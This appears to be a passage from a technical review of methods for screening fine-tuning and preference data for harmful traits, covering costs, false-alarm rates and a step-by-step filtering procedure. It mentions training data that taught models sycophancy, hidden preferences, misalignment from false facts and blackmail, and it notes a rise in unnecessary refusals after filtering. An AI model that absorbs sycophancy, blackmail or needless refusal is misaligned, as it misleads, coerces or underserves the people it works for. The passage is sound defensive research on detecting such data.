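| Min and colleagues | Preference pairs with sycophantic labels | Influence scores, but the reviewers weren't asked about sycophancy |
| Blank and colleagues | Preference pairs that taught a model to abandon correct answers | Neither found the cause |
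| Wang and colleagues | Data with hidden preferences | Activations for three of four targets, but reviewers had already filtered the data |

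## Choosing a screen and running it

The choice of method depends first on the developer's access to the model and then on accuracy. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through an API usually can't record its activations or compute gradients, so they can only use reviewers and, with a large enough budget, datamodels. Someone who has the weights can also use projection, which gives an answer before any training. The table lists what each method requires, and methods with "None" in the last column work before fine-tuning.

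| Method | Named trait | Trait vector | Model weights | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or model reviewer | Yes | No | No | None |
| Raw projection | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Projection difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Pair score for DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, or one if the vector comes from answers after DPO |
| Forecast from average activations | Yes | No | Yes | None |
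| Sparse-autoencoder features of preference pairs | No | No | Yes | None |
| Clusters of preference pairs | No | No | Yes | One |
| Gradient similarity, including LESS | Yes | No | Yes | One |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Yes | No | Yes | One |
| Concept Influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | One |
| MAGIC | Yes | No | Yes | One, with a record of its training steps |
| Datamodel | Yes | No | No | Hundreds |

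Gradient similarity doesn't strictly need a pilot, since you can compute gradients on a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. But Paulo et al. and Goodfire both computed theirs on fine-tuned models, so their results don't show how well the method would work without a pilot.

### The cost of scoring

Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 examples from their dataset of extreme opinions. The last column is accurate only if the time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

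| Method | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 57 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 3.9 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 32.3 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 32.5 hours |

The times for the two influence methods leave out the curvature step, which can take longer than the scoring. When Rosser and Lee ran EK-FAC on 25,000 examples, it took about two hours on eight H200 processors, and computing the curvature took most of that time. They had to compute it only once because it doesn't depend on the behavior. Their model reviewer had to read the data again for each behavior and used even more compute in total.

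To reduce the computation needed for the curvature step, Kowal and colleagues estimated the curvature from 5,000 examples and used only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. They also tried using only every fifth or sixth layer. The resulting scores usually had a correlation above 0.9 with the full scores, but the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 on medical advice and mathematics.

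The projection times don't include making the trait vector. Zeng and colleagues needed about 13 GPU-hours per trait to test every combination of layer and steering strength, far longer than raw projection would take on 100,000 examples. They suggest first grading the unaltered model's answers to 20 to 40 prompts. If the average grade is 70 or more, the trait is probably already too strong for steering to increase it much, and a developer can skip the full test. This shortcut agreed with the full test on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b.

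Computing gradients doesn't have to take 20 times as much GPU time as projection. It takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model once on the same text, and the rest of the gap depends on the software. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) scored about 270,000 examples with Llama 3.1 8B. Influence scores based on compressed gradients took 22 GPU-hours, a comparison of activations took 23, and LESS, which also uses gradients, took 306. The two gradient methods also needed a pilot run on 5% of the data, which took 9.2 GPU-hours.

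However, the low-compute influence scores were poor at choosing training data. Models trained on the top 5% of examples did worse than models trained on a random 5% on six of seven tests of reasoning and reading. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since the highest-ranked examples tend to resemble one another. When they added a term that penalizes similar examples, which added only about 50 seconds per test, the models beat random selection on all seven. The researchers were looking for useful examples, not harmful ones, but a developer who keeps only the "safest" few percent of a dataset could have the same problem.

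### What the prices are now

Goodfire reported the cost of scoring all 378,000 preference pairs in the OLMo 2 data, assuming an H100 processor rents for $2.50 an hour. By late November 2026, the rental price was $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Using a language model to review examples has become much cheaper. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). The previous Luna cost $1 and $6 until July, according to a price list posted under VeitB's *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) on OpenAI's developer forum.

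| Method | Reported cost | Cost at recent prices |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | $30 (12 H100-hours) | $35 |
| Adapted LESS | $320 (128 H100-hours) | $378 |
| Model reviewer | $500 (GPT-5-mini) | about $120 (GPT-6 Luna) |

The $120 estimate assumes 600 input tokens and 200 output tokens for each of the 756,000 responses, so a reviewer that generates long reasoning would cost more.

The probe's cost also excludes building it. Goodfire had to sample 3.2 million answers to find the 150 requests used to build the probe. GPT-5-mini graded all of those answers, over four times as many as it graded to rank the training data. LESS used the same 150 requests. If those costs are included, the reviewer was probably the cheapest of the three. A developer who builds the probe from a few hundred deliberately contrasting responses would avoid most of this expense.

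### The cost of retraining

Wang and colleagues measured how much time their forecast saves compared with fine-tuning on a single A100 processor.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 28 to 42 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 to 123 minutes | 11 to 12 minutes |

The forecast therefore saves less than two hours per dataset. With models of this size, training a pilot and measuring the trait directly usually makes more sense. A forecast is more useful when there are dozens of candidate datasets to compare or when the model is expensive to train.

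A single training run is quick, but testing a filter properly takes many runs. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every filter they tried, and Rosser and Lee spent most of their time and money on retraining. For example, if a developer has 8,747 examples, as in the Reagan dataset, and compares the full data, the filtered data and the data with random examples removed, using five seeds each, that makes 15 runs. At 42 minutes per run, they take 10.5 hours. By Kowal and colleagues' timings, scoring this dataset would take about 8 minutes with raw projection and under three hours with influence functions, not counting the curvature step. At this scale, scoring time is rarely a good reason to choose a less accurate method.

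### When bad examples are rare

In many filtering tests, half the examples are bad. The same error rates give much worse results when bad examples are rare. On the mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, Rosser and Lee's probe caught 76.4% of the bad examples and wrongly flagged 23.6% of the good ones. Their reviewer caught 97.3% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. The table applies these rates to a dataset of 100,000 examples, 1,000 of them bad.

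| | Probe | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples flagged | 764 | 973 |
| Good examples flagged | about 23,400 | about 2,700 |
| Total flagged | about 24,100 | about 3,700 |
| Share of flagged examples that are bad | 3% | 27% |

Good examples outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so even the reviewer's low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

Rosser and Lee removed the top 6,000 of 12,000 examples because they knew that 6,000 were bad, so their cutoff was right only for that mixture. When only 1% of examples are bad, a developer needs a much stricter cutoff. Suppose the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width. If the developer flags only the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, the share of flagged examples that are bad would rise from 3% to about 17% for the probe and from 27% to about 82% for the reviewer. However, the probe would miss about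 830 bad examples instead of 236, and the reviewer would miss about 180 instead of 27. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, especially a reviewer's scores on a short scale, so the developer has to find the cutoff by reading examples.

Requiring both methods to flag an example also reduces false alarms. If their errors were independent, about 1,400 examples would be flagged by both methods at the original cutoffs, and 54% of those would be bad. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since the probe and the reviewer relied on the same rubric.

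Removing the bad examples may be unnecessary if there are too few to produce the trait, but Google DeepMind's results on blackmail show that a developer can't assume bad examples are harmless when they make up 1% of the data.

### From forecast to retraining

Nobody appears to have tested a screening procedure from start to finish. This sequence combines methods that researchers have tested separately, and some of the decisions between them rest on judgment.

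| Step | What it decides | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast the effect of the dataset | Whether to reject the dataset early | Evidence, though forecasts are only modestly accurate |
| 2. Rank the examples cheaply | Which examples to read | Evidence from retraining, mostly on narrow data |
| 3. Read the top examples and a random sample | Where to put the cutoff | Judgment |
| 4. Run a small pilot | Whether the trait appears and whether filtering could remove it | Limited evidence |
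| 5. Compute influence where the rankings disagree | Which disputed examples to change | Evidence for the scores, judgment for using them this way |
| 6. Remove, relabel or replace | How to change the data | Evidence for each option, judgment for choosing between them |
| 7. Retrain and test for other traits | Whether to use the new data | Strong evidence that this is necessary |

To forecast how a dataset will affect a trait, a developer can have a language model search the dataset for harmful patterns and write a report. They can also average the projection difference over a sample of examples. If both point to a large increase in the trait and another dataset is available, switching may be simplest. But a forecast of no change isn't a good reason to skip the pilot, because forecasts have missed very large effects.

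**Ranking.** Using both a reviewer and a projection makes sense because they make different kinds of mistakes. Under the same length assumptions as before, GPT-6 Luna could review 100,000 single responses for about $16. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model that costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, could do it for about $320. At these prices, there is little need to limit the reviewer to examples with high projection scores, which would keep it from seeing any that projection missed. Projection difference takes about two hours longer than raw projection, but is usually worth the extra time. For preference pairs, both methods should compare the accepted response with the rejected one.

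Reading the top 100 examples in each ranking should show whether they share the trait or something else, such as cheerfulness, short responses or refusals. If it's something else, the developer should fix the vector or the rubric before going further. Reading a random sample helps the developer estimate how common bad examples are in the whole dataset. If 300 random examples include no bad ones, the true share is probably below 1%.

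To set the cutoff, the developer can divide the ranking into bands and read about 50 examples from each. Suppose 40 of 50 are bad in the top band, 15 in the second and 1 in the third. Removing the top band is easy to justify, and the third is probably best left alone. Whether to remove the second depends on how valuable its good examples are.

The pilot should use the model that the developer plans to release, because influence rankings often don't transfer well between models. Training on a random 5% of the data is reasonable when there are hundreds of thousands of examples, but a 5% sample of a dataset with 100 bad examples would contain only about five of them. If the dataset has only a few thousand examples, it's better to train on all of them.

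A second copy of the model, trained only on data unrelated to the trait, helps show whether filtering could work. There are three main outcomes:

- If the trait appears in neither copy, even with several seeds, the developer can train on the full dataset and test the result.
- If it appears only in the copy trained on the representative data, removing the right examples may work.
- If it appears in both, removal probably won't work, and the developer should consider replacing responses or adding new data.

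The main evidence for this check is Rosser and Lee's experiment with coding problems, so it may not be reliable for every trait.

**Influence scores** are most useful for examples on which the reviewer and the projection disagree. If each flags 1,000 examples and they agree on 300, scoring the other 1,400 would take about 27 minutes at the speed Kowal and colleagues measured. Using gradient similarity instead would avoid the curvature step. No study has tested whether influence scores settle such disagreements well.

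Quirke and colleagues advise using the method that follows the training run most closely, as far as time and computing power allow. If the developer controls the fine-tuning and can save its intermediate states, that method would be MAGIC. They have used it with LoRA on a model with seven billion parameters and 130 million tokens of data, so it isn't limited to tiny models. For a 42-minute training run, MAGIC would need two to three and a half hours per trait. It scores every example, not only the disputed ones, but its accuracy on traits is still unknown.

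**Changing the data.** Removing the flagged examples is the simplest choice when the pilots suggest that the trait depends on them. For preference pairs, swapping the labels can have a larger effect, but someone should first check in a sample of pairs that the rejected response is better. If most of the flagged responses come from a few source models, dropping those sources may work better than removing single pairs, although it discards more data.

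Replacing flagged responses makes more sense than removing them when the model needs to learn how to handle a kind of prompt. For example, removing every flagged reply to users with mistaken beliefs might leave the model with no examples of polite disagreement. New responses can provide those examples, but the developer should rank and review them the same way as the original data.

**Testing the new model.** The retraining should be repeated with several seeds and compared with retraining after random removal. If the trait remains, removing more examples from the same ranking is unlikely to help unless the first removal reduced the trait more than random removal did. The new model should also be tested for its abilities and for other traits. Testing it only on harmful requests, for example, would have missed the slight rise in unnecessary refusals after Goodfire's filtering.

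Trait vectors can help a developer choose which other traits to test, but they won't find every problem. *Knowingly Wrong* compared two sets of texts that taught Qwen3.6-27B the same seven false facts in different ways, and projected both sets onto vectors for eight undesirable traits. Only the sycophancy vector separated the set that caused misalignment from the other set on all seven facts, so a developer who had checked just one of the other traits could easily have missed the difference. The researchers don't expect the same signal in texts written another way, and they point out that eight fixed vectors can't reveal a failure nobody anticipated. To look for such failures, a developer could read a few hundred ordinary answers from the new model alongside the original model's answers to the same prompts.
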